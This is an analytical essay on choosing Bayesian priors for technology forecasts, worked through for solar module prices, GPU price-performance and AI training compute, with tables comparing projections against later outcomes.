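Wagenvoort's thesis is a rare direct test of priors that apply across technologies. It models adoption with S-curves, which grow almost exponentially at first and then level off, and makes Bayesian forecasts from early points in each technology's history. One version uses a very wide prior for the curve's final level and timing. A second sets the prior with the same moderately informative rule for every technology. A third adjusts the prior to how far adoption seems to have progressed, which an analyst could often judge from the shape of the curve.

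The wide prior gave the largest errors and the stage-dependent prior the smallest, with clear gains for forecasts made at 5% of final adoption. A related paper, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), reports that the method's point forecasts are typically within a factor of two, even from that early stage and decades ahead. These results are encouraging for informative priors in general, but they are weaker evidence for a pooled prior on growth rates, because all three versions use the same broad prior for the growth rate and differ only in their priors for the final level and timing. Some of the thesis's settings were also chosen using the same 120 technologies on which they were tested.

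Wagenvoort also found that narrow priors close to the truth improve forecasts, but substantially worsen them for technologies that fit the priors poorly. Even with the moderately informative rule, the forecast intervals were too narrow, especially on the upper side. The correction stretches the distance between the median and the upper tail, on a logarithmic scale, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6, depending on how far adoption has progressed. Forecasts on simulated data that followed the model exactly needed almost no stretching, which suggests that most of the overconfidence comes from real technologies departing from the model.

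## Solar modules: priors checked against what happened

Solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity, offer a test whose outcome is largely known. Farmer and Lafond ended their study with a forecast of module prices from data up to 2013, and there are now 12 more years of prices to compare with it. The same years show how forecasters with different priors would have fared. (The priors below are assumptions. The updates, and the price ranges calculated from Farmer and Lafond's formula, are illustrations.)

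### The 2013 forecast and later prices

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82. From 33 yearly price changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a rate of decline of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. They expected modules to keep getting about 10% cheaper every year, and put the chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013 at roughly 5%. A large departure from the trend in the early 2000s raised that chance by increasing the estimated volatility.

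Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* gives a 2019 price of $0.38 a watt. The best official source for 2025 is the annual cost report from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). That report, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), lists prices in Europe by type of module. High-efficiency modules cost $0.15 a watt. Bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides and had 68% of the market, cost $0.27.

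The table gives prices per watt in 2025 dollars. The conversion assumes that US prices in general rose by about 10% from 2013 to 2019 and by 36% from 2013 to 2025, so the 2013 module price is $1.12.

| Year | Median forecast | 95% range | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.61 | $0.22 to $1.72 | $0.47 |
| 2025 | $0.34 | $0.07 to $1.67 | $0.15 (high-efficiency), $0.27 (bifacial) |
| 2030 | $0.20 | $0.03 to $1.54 | |

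Prices fell faster than the median forecast but stayed inside the range. High-efficiency modules were already cheaper in 2025 than the median forecast for 2030. However, the top of the 2025 range is about 25 times its bottom, so staying inside it is not a demanding test.

The realised growth rate since 2013 is 0.12 for bifacial modules and 0.17 for high-efficiency ones, so prices halved every 5.9 and 4.2 years respectively. The difference comes from the choice of product, and a longer record would not remove it. Long price series also mix sources. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources and uses European benchmark prices from 2010 onwards.

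### Expert forecasts and trend models

Many energy forecasts come from expert elicitation, a structured survey in which specialists give a range of possible future costs with probabilities. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested such surveys against four statistical methods, some of which predict costs from the passage of time and others from installed capacity. They made forecasts from various past years and compared them with actual costs in 2019.

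*How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, lists the six technologies compared: solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, nuclear electricity and two types of electrolysis cell. The statistical methods did better than the experts on both of the study's measures. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies.

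However, both approaches were too pessimistic. Median forecasts exceeded the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy, social and market forces.

This is good evidence against relying on experts' stated ranges, but six technologies are a small sample. They share an end date and many of the same policies, and no forecast extended more than ten years ahead. The researchers caution against concluding that models beat experts in most cases, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from CMCC, a climate research centre.

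The experts' ranges also tend to be narrow. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, they were generally narrower than the models' ranges. Farmer and Lafond had found the same when they compared their solar forecast with one set of individual experts' predictions for the cost of solar electricity. But another survey, which asked for the probability that modules would cost less than $0.30 a watt in 2030, was broadly in line with their forecast. Their formula puts that probability at about 75%.

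### Two priors, updated from 2013

Suppose that in 2013 one forecaster relies on experts and another on the record of other technologies. Experts usually predict costs rather than growth rates, so the expert prior here is stylised, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Its mean is slower than the past trend and its spread is fairly narrow, consistent with the faults Meng and colleagues found. At a volatility of 0.15, this prior carries as much weight as 25 years of data.

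The second forecaster starts with the broad prior from the 53 technologies, which has a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.15 and counts only as much as one year of data. Adding the 33 yearly changes in module prices up to 2013 gives an estimate of 0.10, which counts as much as 34 years of data. The first forecaster does not add those changes because the experts' opinions already reflect them.

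Both then add the data in two blocks, 2013 to 2019 and 2019 to 2025. The table shows the estimated growth rates with 95% intervals.

| Data up to | Realised rate since 2013 | Expert prior | Cross-technology prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | | 0.050 (−0.01 to 0.11) | 0.100 (0.05 to 0.15) |
| 2019 | 0.144 | 0.068 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.107 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| 2025, bifacial | 0.118 | 0.072 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.105 (0.06 to 0.15) |
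| 2025, high-efficiency | 0.167 | 0.088 (0.04 to 0.14) | 0.118 (0.07 to 0.16) |

The two estimates were 0.05 apart in 2013 and are still about 0.03 apart 12 years later. If prices kept falling at the high-efficiency rate, the gap would take about 60 years from 2013 to shrink to 0.01, or about 90 years at the bifacial rate.

The second forecaster's interval contains the realised rate in 2019, but the expert-based interval does not. Both contain the 2025 rate for bifacial modules, though the expert-based interval only just includes it. Both miss the rate for high-efficiency modules, the second forecaster's narrowly and the expert-based interval clearly.

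A fairer test also allows for the shocks of those 12 years, as the earlier check on the invented forecaster's prior did. On that test, the rate for high-efficiency modules was 2.2 standard deviations above what the expert prior implied in 2013, and 1.3 above what the other forecaster expected. For bifacial modules, the figures are 1.3 and 0.4. The expert prior therefore looks poor, but how poor depends on which module one treats as the successor to the 2013 modules.

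The narrowness of the expert prior contributed at least as much to the error as its mean did. If the first forecaster had kept the mean of 0.05 but doubled the standard deviation to 0.06, the prior would have had the weight of about six years of data. The two estimates would have been only 0.01 apart by 2019, and by 2025 the expert-based interval would have contained both realised rates. This seems the most useful result, because a forecaster in 2013 could not have known that the experts' central estimate was too slow, but could have doubted its precision.

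The cross-technology approach did well mainly because its prior was weak and had little effect on the estimate, which came mostly from solar's own record. However, a forecaster who considered solar modules closer to chemicals than to computer chips might have dropped the four hardware technologies and DNA sequencing from the comparison group. The remaining technologies, excluding solar, have a mean rate of about 0.06 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. A prior based on them is as slow and as narrow as the stylised expert's, so it too carries as much weight as 25 years of data. Even after adding the 33 years of solar prices, the estimate in 2013 would have been 0.083 instead of 0.10.

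### The cost of a slow prior, and when it helps

An error in the growth rate compounds. From the 2013 price, the expert prior implies a median of $0.48 a watt in 2030, while the other forecaster's estimate implies $0.20. By 2050 the two forecasts would differ by a factor of more than six. A tenfold fall in price would take 46 years under the expert prior and 23 under the other estimate.

Over short horizons, such an error is hard to distinguish from random shocks. Suppose the true rate is 0.10 and the forecaster uses 0.05. After τ years, the logarithm of the forecast price is too high by 0.05τ, while independent shocks typically move the logarithm of the actual price by 0.15√τ. The error exceeds the typical effect of the shocks only after nine years, or after about 17 years with the autocorrelation that Farmer and Lafond used.

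But a slow prior can still improve an estimate from a short record. Let b be the difference between the prior mean and the true rate. Averaged over the shocks that might have occurred, the posterior mean has a smaller squared error than the fitted rate alone if

b² < σ²/n + 2s₀²

The first term on the right is the variance of the fitted rate after n years, and s₀ is the standard deviation of the prior. With five years of module prices, the expert prior helps if the true rate is below about 0.13. If the true rate is 0.10, the prior reduces the typical error from 0.067 to 0.043, even though its centre is half the true value. With 33 years of data, the same prior helps only if the true rate is below about 0.10.

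The costs of entire solar power plants show both effects. According to Dardour and colleagues, the average installed cost of large plants fell from $5,399 per kilowatt in 2010 to $3,183 in 2013 and $667 in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. The growth rate was 0.18 over the first three years and 0.13 over the next 12. The table shows the 2025 costs a forecaster would have predicted from the first three years alone and from combining them with each prior, assuming the same volatility as for modules.

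| Prior | Growth rate used | Forecast for 2025 (dollars per kilowatt) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.176 | 384 |
| Cross-technology | 0.160 | 469 |
| Expert | 0.064 | 1,485 |
| Actual | 0.130 | 667 |

The weak prior moves the forecast in the right direction by moderating the rate fitted to three unusually fast years. The narrow expert prior overcorrects, making the forecast more than twice the actual cost, a larger error than with no prior. This is consistent with the formula, which describes the average over many possible records. In this record, the fitted rate happened to be closer to the later rate than the prior was.

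### The case for expert priors

The main argument for consulting experts is that they can take account of things missing from a price series, such as materials, planned factories, policy and research that has not yet affected prices. For a new technology with no cost record, they may be the only source.

Solar provides some support for combining prior beliefs with recent trend data. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, which extrapolated the cost of solar electricity from data up to 2009, notes that costs had recently risen, partly because materials had become more expensive. Industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived, and they were right. A forecaster who fitted a trend only to those few years would have been badly misled.

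Knowledge of the market also matters when interpreting the latest prices. Dardour and colleagues report that overcapacity pushed Chinese manufacturers to sell modules close to or below the cost of making them. They judge that by the end of 2025, prices had little room to fall further. Prices rose by 5% to 14% in early 2026, and in April China removed a tax refund on exported modules, which raised prices abroad further. If 2025 prices were 20% below a sustainable level, the underlying rate of price decline for high-efficiency modules since 2013 was about 0.15 instead of 0.17.

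However, predictions of a price floor deserve some caution. In 2021, a shortage of polysilicon, the raw material for most solar cells, raised module prices. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz at the time that falling prices might reach a floor. By 2025, module prices in Europe were at record lows.

Gambhir also suggested that experts' forecasts might be too slow because anyone predicting an 80% fall in ten years risks ridicule. Such a fall corresponds to a growth rate of 0.16, almost exactly what high-efficiency modules achieved. If experts hold back for this reason, their published forecasts understate the fall they privately expect, and surveying more experts would not correct the error.

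The strongest evidence against the argument from special knowledge is Meng and colleagues' explanation of the errors, which they attribute to policy and market change. Experts should be able to foresee such change, yet they generally underestimated the resulting fall in costs by more than simple trend models did. The problem may have continued. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 dataset for energy planners, cites recent studies that find many projections still too pessimistic, especially for solar and batteries.

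Experts are sometimes too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. Adding a fixed correction for pessimism to every expert prior would have made those forecasts worse. Experts also revise their views. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* describes a 2020 survey whose respondents expected much lower costs than those surveyed in 2015, partly because costs had fallen so quickly in between.

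Asking experts about a technology may work better than asking them about its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs. Analysts then use past data on similar technologies to convert the ratings into a range of experience rates, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production. For solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is weaker evidence than a forecast, because the developers ran the check after the costs were known and wide ranges overlap more easily. Still, the method uses experts to choose the comparison group and takes the growth rates from data. The choice of group moved the 2013 solar estimate from 0.10 to 0.083.

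## Graphics processors: many products, few independent years

Solar modules supplied one price a year, so nobody could mistake that record for a large sample. Computer chips are different. Manufacturers release dozens of graphics processors (GPUs) every year, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and a regression on several hundred of them gives a growth rate with a very small standard error. If that standard error is right, the data overwhelm almost any prior. If it is several times too small, the prior still matters a great deal. (The updates, weights and waiting times below are illustrations.)

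### Computation per dollar and Moore's law

Computation per dollar is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, divided by its price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts arithmetic operations on 32-bit numbers and adjusts prices for inflation.

A forecaster might start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If arithmetic speed rises in step with the number of transistors and a chip's price stays the same, computation per dollar also doubles every two years, a growth rate of 0.35. Adding a standard deviation of 0.05 gives the narrower of the two priors applied earlier to transistor costs. Its 95% range covers doubling times from about 1.5 to 2.8 years.

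Neither condition holds exactly. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that launch prices rose by about 15% a year between 2007 and 2025, but speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose by 62% a year, helped by circuits specialised for AI. The two departures largely cancel, and 16-bit computation per dollar grew by 41% a year (0.34 in natural log units). Moore's law was a good guide here partly by luck, which is a reason to give the prior less weight.

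Older estimates also suggest a wider prior. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists eight estimates from five earlier studies of computer price-performance, with doubling times from 1.5 to 4.4 years. The corresponding growth rates average 0.35, the same as Moore's law, but their standard deviation is 0.11. One of the eight estimates comes from a dataset that Epoch AI later included in its own, so a forecaster who used both that estimate and Epoch AI's dataset would count some chips twice. Leaving out the estimate barely changes the average or the standard deviation.

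Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines contains an informal version of the update. As Epoch AI quotes it, the report assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years, slower than Moore's law but faster than the three to four years Cotra saw in data from about 2008 to 2018. If Moore's law means doubling every two years, this assumption gives the recent data between 40% and 60% of the weight.

### The 2022 fit

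In 2022, Epoch AI merged two existing datasets into a sample of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. A straight-line fit to the logarithm of 32-bit computation per dollar gave a doubling time of 2.46 years. Epoch AI also fitted trends to several smaller groups of GPUs.

| Chips | Number | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24 to 2.72 |
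| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54 to 3.52 |
| All with 16-bit data | 91 | 2.3 | 1.69 to 3.62 |

Epoch AI preferred the estimated doubling time of about 2.5 years. It suspected that the faster rate for machine-learning chips partly reflected laboratories buying better chips over time. Given the data, it considered a doubling time below two years or above three implausible.

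For the full sample, the growth rate is 0.282 and the interval implies a standard error of 0.014. This standard error is less than a third of the prior's standard deviation, but it is correct only if the 470 chips' deviations from the trend are roughly independent.

### Why chips released together are not independent

Many graphics processors share a design with others. Epoch AI's hardware data list five versions of Nvidia's V100 with the same release date in March 2018. Four perform 16 trillion 32-bit operations a second and the fifth performs 14 trillion. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the full design behind Nvidia's H100 has 18,432 units for 32-bit arithmetic, but every board sold has either 16,896 or 14,592 of them working, partly so that the manufacturer can disable defective units and still sell the chip. Their dataset of 102 GPUs covers only 12 generations of chip design, and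 they could find prices for only 68 of the GPUs.

If a generation of chips is unusually good, most of its products will lie above the trend line, and an ordinary regression will count that one success many times. Chips also share manufacturing processes, and a surge in demand can raise many of their prices at once.

Some new products contain no new technology. Nvidia made the A800 to comply with US export rules, using essentially the same chip as the A100 but with slower connections to other chips. The A800 came out in 2022 with the same 32-bit speed as the A100 had in 2020. A regression that includes it as a separate product counts a release prompted by export rules as evidence of two years without progress.

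### The same data, counted twice

The uncertainty in the growth rate has two parts. One comes from differences between products and shrinks as the sample grows. The other comes from yearly shocks that all products share, and it shrinks only as the record gets longer. If these shocks are permanent, as in the random walk with drift that seemed safer for costs, the variance of the fitted rate is roughly

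0.014² + σ²/15

for 15 yearly steps. Farmer and Lafond's line relating volatility to the rate of improvement gives σ = 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.28 = 0.23. The second part alone therefore contributes a standard error of 0.23/√15 = 0.06, more than four times the regression's figure. Collecting ten times as many GPUs from the same years would reduce the first part from 0.014 to 0.004 and leave the second at 0.06.

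The table combines the fitted rate of 0.282 with the prior of 0.35 ± 0.05, using each standard error in turn.

| Basis of the estimate | Weight on the data | Growth rate | Doubling time (years) | Years to a thousandfold gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0% | 0.350 | 1.98 | 19.7 (15 to 27) |
| 470 independent chips (error 0.014) | 93% | 0.287 | 2.42 | 24.1 (22 to 27) |
| 15 steps of a random walk (error 0.06) | 41% | 0.322 | 2.15 | 21.5 (17 to 28) |
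| Data alone | 100% | 0.282 | 2.46 | 24.5 |

The choice of standard error moves the central forecast by 2.6 years, more than half the gap between the forecasts from the prior alone and the data alone. The larger standard error also makes the interval more than twice as wide. Even the wider interval leaves out future shocks, which would contribute more uncertainty over 21 years than the estimate of the growth rate does.

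Under the random walk, this prior counts as much as about 22 years of data, so a record that began in 2006 would not outweigh it until about 2028. If shocks have the autocorrelation that best matched Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, the prior counts as much as about 41 years of data, and the 15 steps get only 27% of the weight.

However, these results depend on a prior that the earlier estimates suggest is too narrow. A wider prior, with a standard deviation of 0.11, carries as much weight as about four and a half years of data. The data then get 98% of the weight if the chips are independent, giving a forecast of 24.4 years, and 77% under the random walk, giving 23.2 years. With the wider prior, the choice between these assumptions therefore changes the forecast by only 1.2 years.

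The volatility is the least reliable input because it comes from a line fitted mostly to the costs of chemicals and metals. If the true volatility were 0.12, the standard error would be 0.03, and the data would get about 72% of the weight when combined with the narrow prior.

### Ways to correct the standard error

The simplest correction is to average the logarithm of computation per dollar across the chips released each year and use the yearly changes as the data. The number of observations then matches the number of years, and the changes give a direct estimate of σ. But the average also moves when the mix of products changes, for example when a manufacturer releases many cheap cards one year and mostly expensive ones the next.

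Clustered standard errors keep all the products in the regression but allow those in a group to share their errors. For each generation, the analyst multiplies every chip's deviation from the line by the distance of its release date from the average date, and adds up the results. The variance of the slope is then approximately

(sum over generations of each total squared) / (sum over chips of squared date distances)²

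If the chips in a generation all lie above the line, their deviations are added together before being squared, so the variance is larger than if the chips were independent. Del Sozzo and colleagues report robust standard errors, which in their usual form allow for some chips scattering more widely than others but not for chips in a generation deviating together. The paper does not mention clustering.

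Clustering standard errors by generation accounts for near-duplicate products, but with only 12 generations the errors still tend to be too small. The method also assumes that generations are independent. If shocks are permanent, as in a random walk, this assumption fails because each generation starts from the level the previous one reached.

A hierarchical model can handle both. It gives each year a common level, Lₜ, around which that year's products vary:

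log computation per dollar of a product = Lₜ + product difference

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + g + shared shock

The prior on the growth rate g enters through the second equation. Data on hundreds of products fix each year's level fairly precisely, but the model still has only 15 steps between levels from which to estimate g. Adding a term for each chip generation would account for shared designs. This model seems the best choice when product data are available, although with so few steps σ will also need a prior, which Farmer and Lafond's line could supply.

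### Estimates since 2023

Epoch AI's more recent work gives a faster rate. When it introduced its hardware database, Epoch AI reported that leading AI chips were becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year, a doubling time of 2.6 years. Its latest analysis covers 24 chips and weights each one by how much buyers spent on it. It found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation, a doubling time of 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still gives the same rate.

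This method avoids giving near-duplicate products equal weight, but it covers only 12 quarters, and most of the growth came from one event. Performance per dollar rose by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Quarterly averages recalculated from Epoch AI's table rose by 16% to 25% in each of four consecutive quarters and changed by no more than about 6% in any of the other seven. The four large rises mostly reflect that one change of generation.

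The published estimate is equivalent to a growth rate of 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.06. When it is combined with the Moore's law prior of 0.35 ± 0.05, it has 40% of the weight, and the forecast time for a thousandfold gain is 18.7 years. Under a random walk, only the first and last quarters determine the fitted rate. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in the two and three-quarter years between those quarters, a rate of 0.33 and a doubling time of 2.1 years. With the same volatility as before, 0.23, the standard error is 0.14. The data then have 11% of the weight, and the forecast is 19.8 years, almost the same as from the prior alone.

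So the apparent acceleration from 2.5 years to 1.7 is weak evidence that the underlying rate has changed. Blackwell may be the start of a faster trend or just one good generation after a flat period. Two or three more generations would help distinguish these possibilities. The two estimates also measure different things, so a forecaster should not simply use the posterior from the 2022 data as the prior for the new series.

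### What counts as computation

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated several growth rates from the same 68 priced GPUs, and these rates differ by far more than the regression's standard error of 0.014.

| Quantity per dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations, with sparsity | 50% | 1.7 | 17 |
| 16-bit operations | 41% | 2.0 | 20 |
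| 32-bit operations | 31% | 2.5 | 25 |
| Memory size | 9% | 8.0 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8% | 9.2 | 92 |

Sparsity is a hardware shortcut that can double the speed, but only when at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data benefits little from faster arithmetic, so the last row may be the relevant one for it.

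The formula is meaningful only if the prior and the data refer to the same quantity, so a prior on g cannot correct for choosing the wrong row. If a forecaster combined the Moore's law prior with the memory-size trend, giving the data 41% of the weight, the result would be a growth rate of 0.24, which describes neither arithmetic nor memory.

Even a single row can mix different kinds of progress. Nvidia's GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for the earlier chips. They estimate that adding 16-bit hardware, and then circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Spread over the 18 years of data, a tenfold gain contributes 0.13 a year. Without it, the growth rate per dollar would be about 0.21 instead of 0.34, and the doubling time would be more than three years. A forecaster who extends the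 full trend assumes that chip designers will find more improvements of that size.

Repeatedly switching to less precise numbers exaggerates progress further. Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold gain in AI computing speed between 2016 and 2024, a doubling time of 0.8 years, but this compares 16-bit arithmetic on the old chip to 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity on the new one. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the number of bits cannot keep falling. Epoch AI's estimate since 2023 avoids most of this problem by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each.

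Analysts can disagree even when they choose the same number format. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit speed per chip grows 62% a year, while Epoch AI estimates 36%. Epoch AI covers more manufacturers and treats the specialised circuits as a separate category. The gap between the two logarithmic growth rates is 0.18 a year, more than three times the standard deviation of the Moore's law prior.

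### What counts as the price

Large buyers negotiate discounts, and Nvidia usually announces no official price for its top datacentre chips. Epoch AI fills the gaps in its database from news reports and price archives. For an earlier estimate, it divided the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so the result includes the cost of connecting the GPUs. Adjusting for inflation raises the growth rate since 2023 from 45% to 49% a year, a difference of about 0.03 on the logarithmic scale, or twice the standard error of the 2022 regression.

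Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips or rent them out, so Epoch AI prices these chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys about two and a half times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Part of that difference is due to the profit margin included in Nvidia's price. A shift in spending from Nvidia to Google would raise average performance per dollar even if no chip improved.

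People who rent computing power may see a different trend from those who buy chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices rose 40% as demand for AI services grew. For renters, that cancels almost a year of progress at the Moore's law rate. By contrast, Epoch AI's estimate of the H100's purchase price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

Rental prices also depend on whether the record uses advertised or transaction prices. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, 29% above the transaction price of $2.74. Switching from advertised to transaction prices partway through a three-year record could alone add 0.08 a year to the growth rate of computation per dollar.

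All these measures use a chip's peak speed, which real programs rarely reach. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an analysis from November 2026 in which the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Forecasting how much work AI agents will do per dollar would therefore require a separate trend, with its own prior, for the work done per unit of computation.

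## Training compute: when the prior and the data disagree sharply

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. It has grown much faster than the computation a dollar buys, because developers have also bought more chips and trained for longer. A forecaster whose prior comes from Moore's law therefore faces data that the prior almost rules out, and the conjugate formula handles that situation badly. (The updates, waiting times and error calculations below are illustrations.)

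### Published growth rates

In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.43 months since 2012. The research project AI Impacts reproduces OpenAI's chart of these runs and its rule for selecting them. OpenAI chose runs that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute.

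Later estimates of growth are mostly lower. They come from Epoch AI, whose database covers "notable" models. A model qualifies if its paper has over 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, it is historically important, or it has many users.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Growth rate g | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection | 2012–2018 | 11× | 2.42 | 3.4 |
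| Notable | 2010–2022 | 4× | 1.39 | 6 |
| Notable | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 1.41 | 5.9 |
| Ten largest at each date | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 1.67 | 5.0 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 1.44 | 5.8 |
| Ten largest, with them | 2018–2024 | 3.3× | 1.19 | 7.0 |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 2.25 | 3.7 |
| Notable | 2010–2025 | 4.7× | 1.55 | 5.4 |
| Frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5× | 1.61 | 5.2 |

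The choice of models affects the growth rate much more than sampling error does. For notable models up to 2024, the 90% interval is 3.7× to 4.6× a year, or about 0.11 on either side of the growth rate, while the growth rates in the table span a range of more than 1.2.

One reason fast growth may not last is that it can come from catching up. Language models started with little training compute, and Epoch AI thinks it grew quickly until they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds around 2020. Growth among the ten largest language models then slowed to about 5× a year. A forecaster who extended the 9.5× trend would have assumed that the catch-up growth would continue indefinitely.

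Outliers are another reason. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017, used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. The estimates for them may also be wrong. A later Epoch AI table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 operations, and at that level it would not be an outlier, since the figure is a tenth of that for a Google translation system released a year earlier.

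Short records are no safer to rely on than long ones. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4× a year, but with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. Overall, it recommended in 2024 assuming growth of 4× to 5× a year. Its current estimate for frontier language models is 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

The data conflict with Moore's law under any reasonable choice of models. Even the slowest rate in the table is nearly three times 0.42, the growth rate that corresponds to doubling every 20 months, which was the usual pace before 2010.

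### The 2022 projection

In 2022, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla projected training compute from a dataset of more than a hundred milestone models, the earliest from 1952. They assumed that the doubling time, recently about six months, would eventually return to about 20 months, reasoning that training budgets cannot grow far faster than the economy for long.

The projection blends the two growth rates with a weighted geometric mean:

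g(t) = (fast rate)^w × (slow rate)^(1 − w)

The weight w falls smoothly from 1 in 2022 to about 0.5 at the "reversion date", then continues towards zero. At w = 0.5, compute would still double every 11 months, so the reversion date marks the middle of a gradual slowdown.

They estimated the fast rate from models released after 2010. For the slow rate, they took the geometric mean of the rate fitted to the older models and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time. They did this to make the slow rate more precise, because they considered Moore's law better established than their few old data points suggested.

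The average uses the 20-month figure as an informal but very strong prior. It treats the figure as exact, which halves the standard error of the fitted rate on a log scale. A conjugate update that gave the prior and the data equal weight would reduce the standard error only to 71% of its original value, because the prior would have its own uncertainty. The older data alone had also given roughly 20 months, so the figure may not be fully independent of them.

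The reversion date has an explicit prior, a mixture of three scenarios.

| Scenario | Time for the cost of computation to fall tenfold | Fast growth continues for | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle | 7 years | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 18 years | 0.05 |

Cheaper and more specialised hardware lets the fast trend last longer, because budgets don't have to grow as quickly to sustain it. In the bearish scenario, budgets would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year, or roughly 14,000-fold over eight years. Epoch AI reports that training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year.

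Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla then simulated 10,000 paths, each time resampling the models, refitting both rates and drawing a reversion date. The median size of the largest training run was 10^25.9 operations in 2025, 10^28.7 in 2030, 10^32.4 in 2040 and 10^35.3 in 2050. They compared these figures with Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", six estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative AI system. The projection passed the lowest anchor in August 2030, the median one in August 2046 (95% interval June 2039 to July 2060) and the highest in May 2072. It left out improvements in algorithms, and they described it as an extrapolation of past trends, separate from their overall forecast.

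The reversion date mainly affects the later projections. If compute quadrupled every year from the 2025 median, it would reach 10^28.9 operations in 2030, less than twice the projected figure. By 2050 it would reach about 10^41, roughly 500,000 times the projection.

### How the projection has fared

The median projection for 2025 was about 8 × 10^25 operations, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. This was close at the start of the year, when the largest run in Epoch AI's table was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, a little below the median. It was too low by February, when xAI released Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10^26. In July xAI released Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26, which is six times the median and well above the top of the range.

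In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Interpolating between the projection's medians for 2025 and 2030 gives about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for that month, almost exactly the size of Grok 4. The size of the largest run grows in jumps, so a comparison just after a record makes a smooth projection look too slow. Companies also keep many figures secret, so there may be larger undisclosed runs.

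A forecast made in mid-2020 would have been much less certain. Epoch AI found that training compute grew 3.2× a year across all notable models released before June 2020, and 6.9× a year across only the largest. Extrapolating from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at these rates gives between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 operations for the largest model in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

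### Averaging two incompatible rates

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla used the fast rate and the slow rate one after the other, whereas the conjugate formula would average them.

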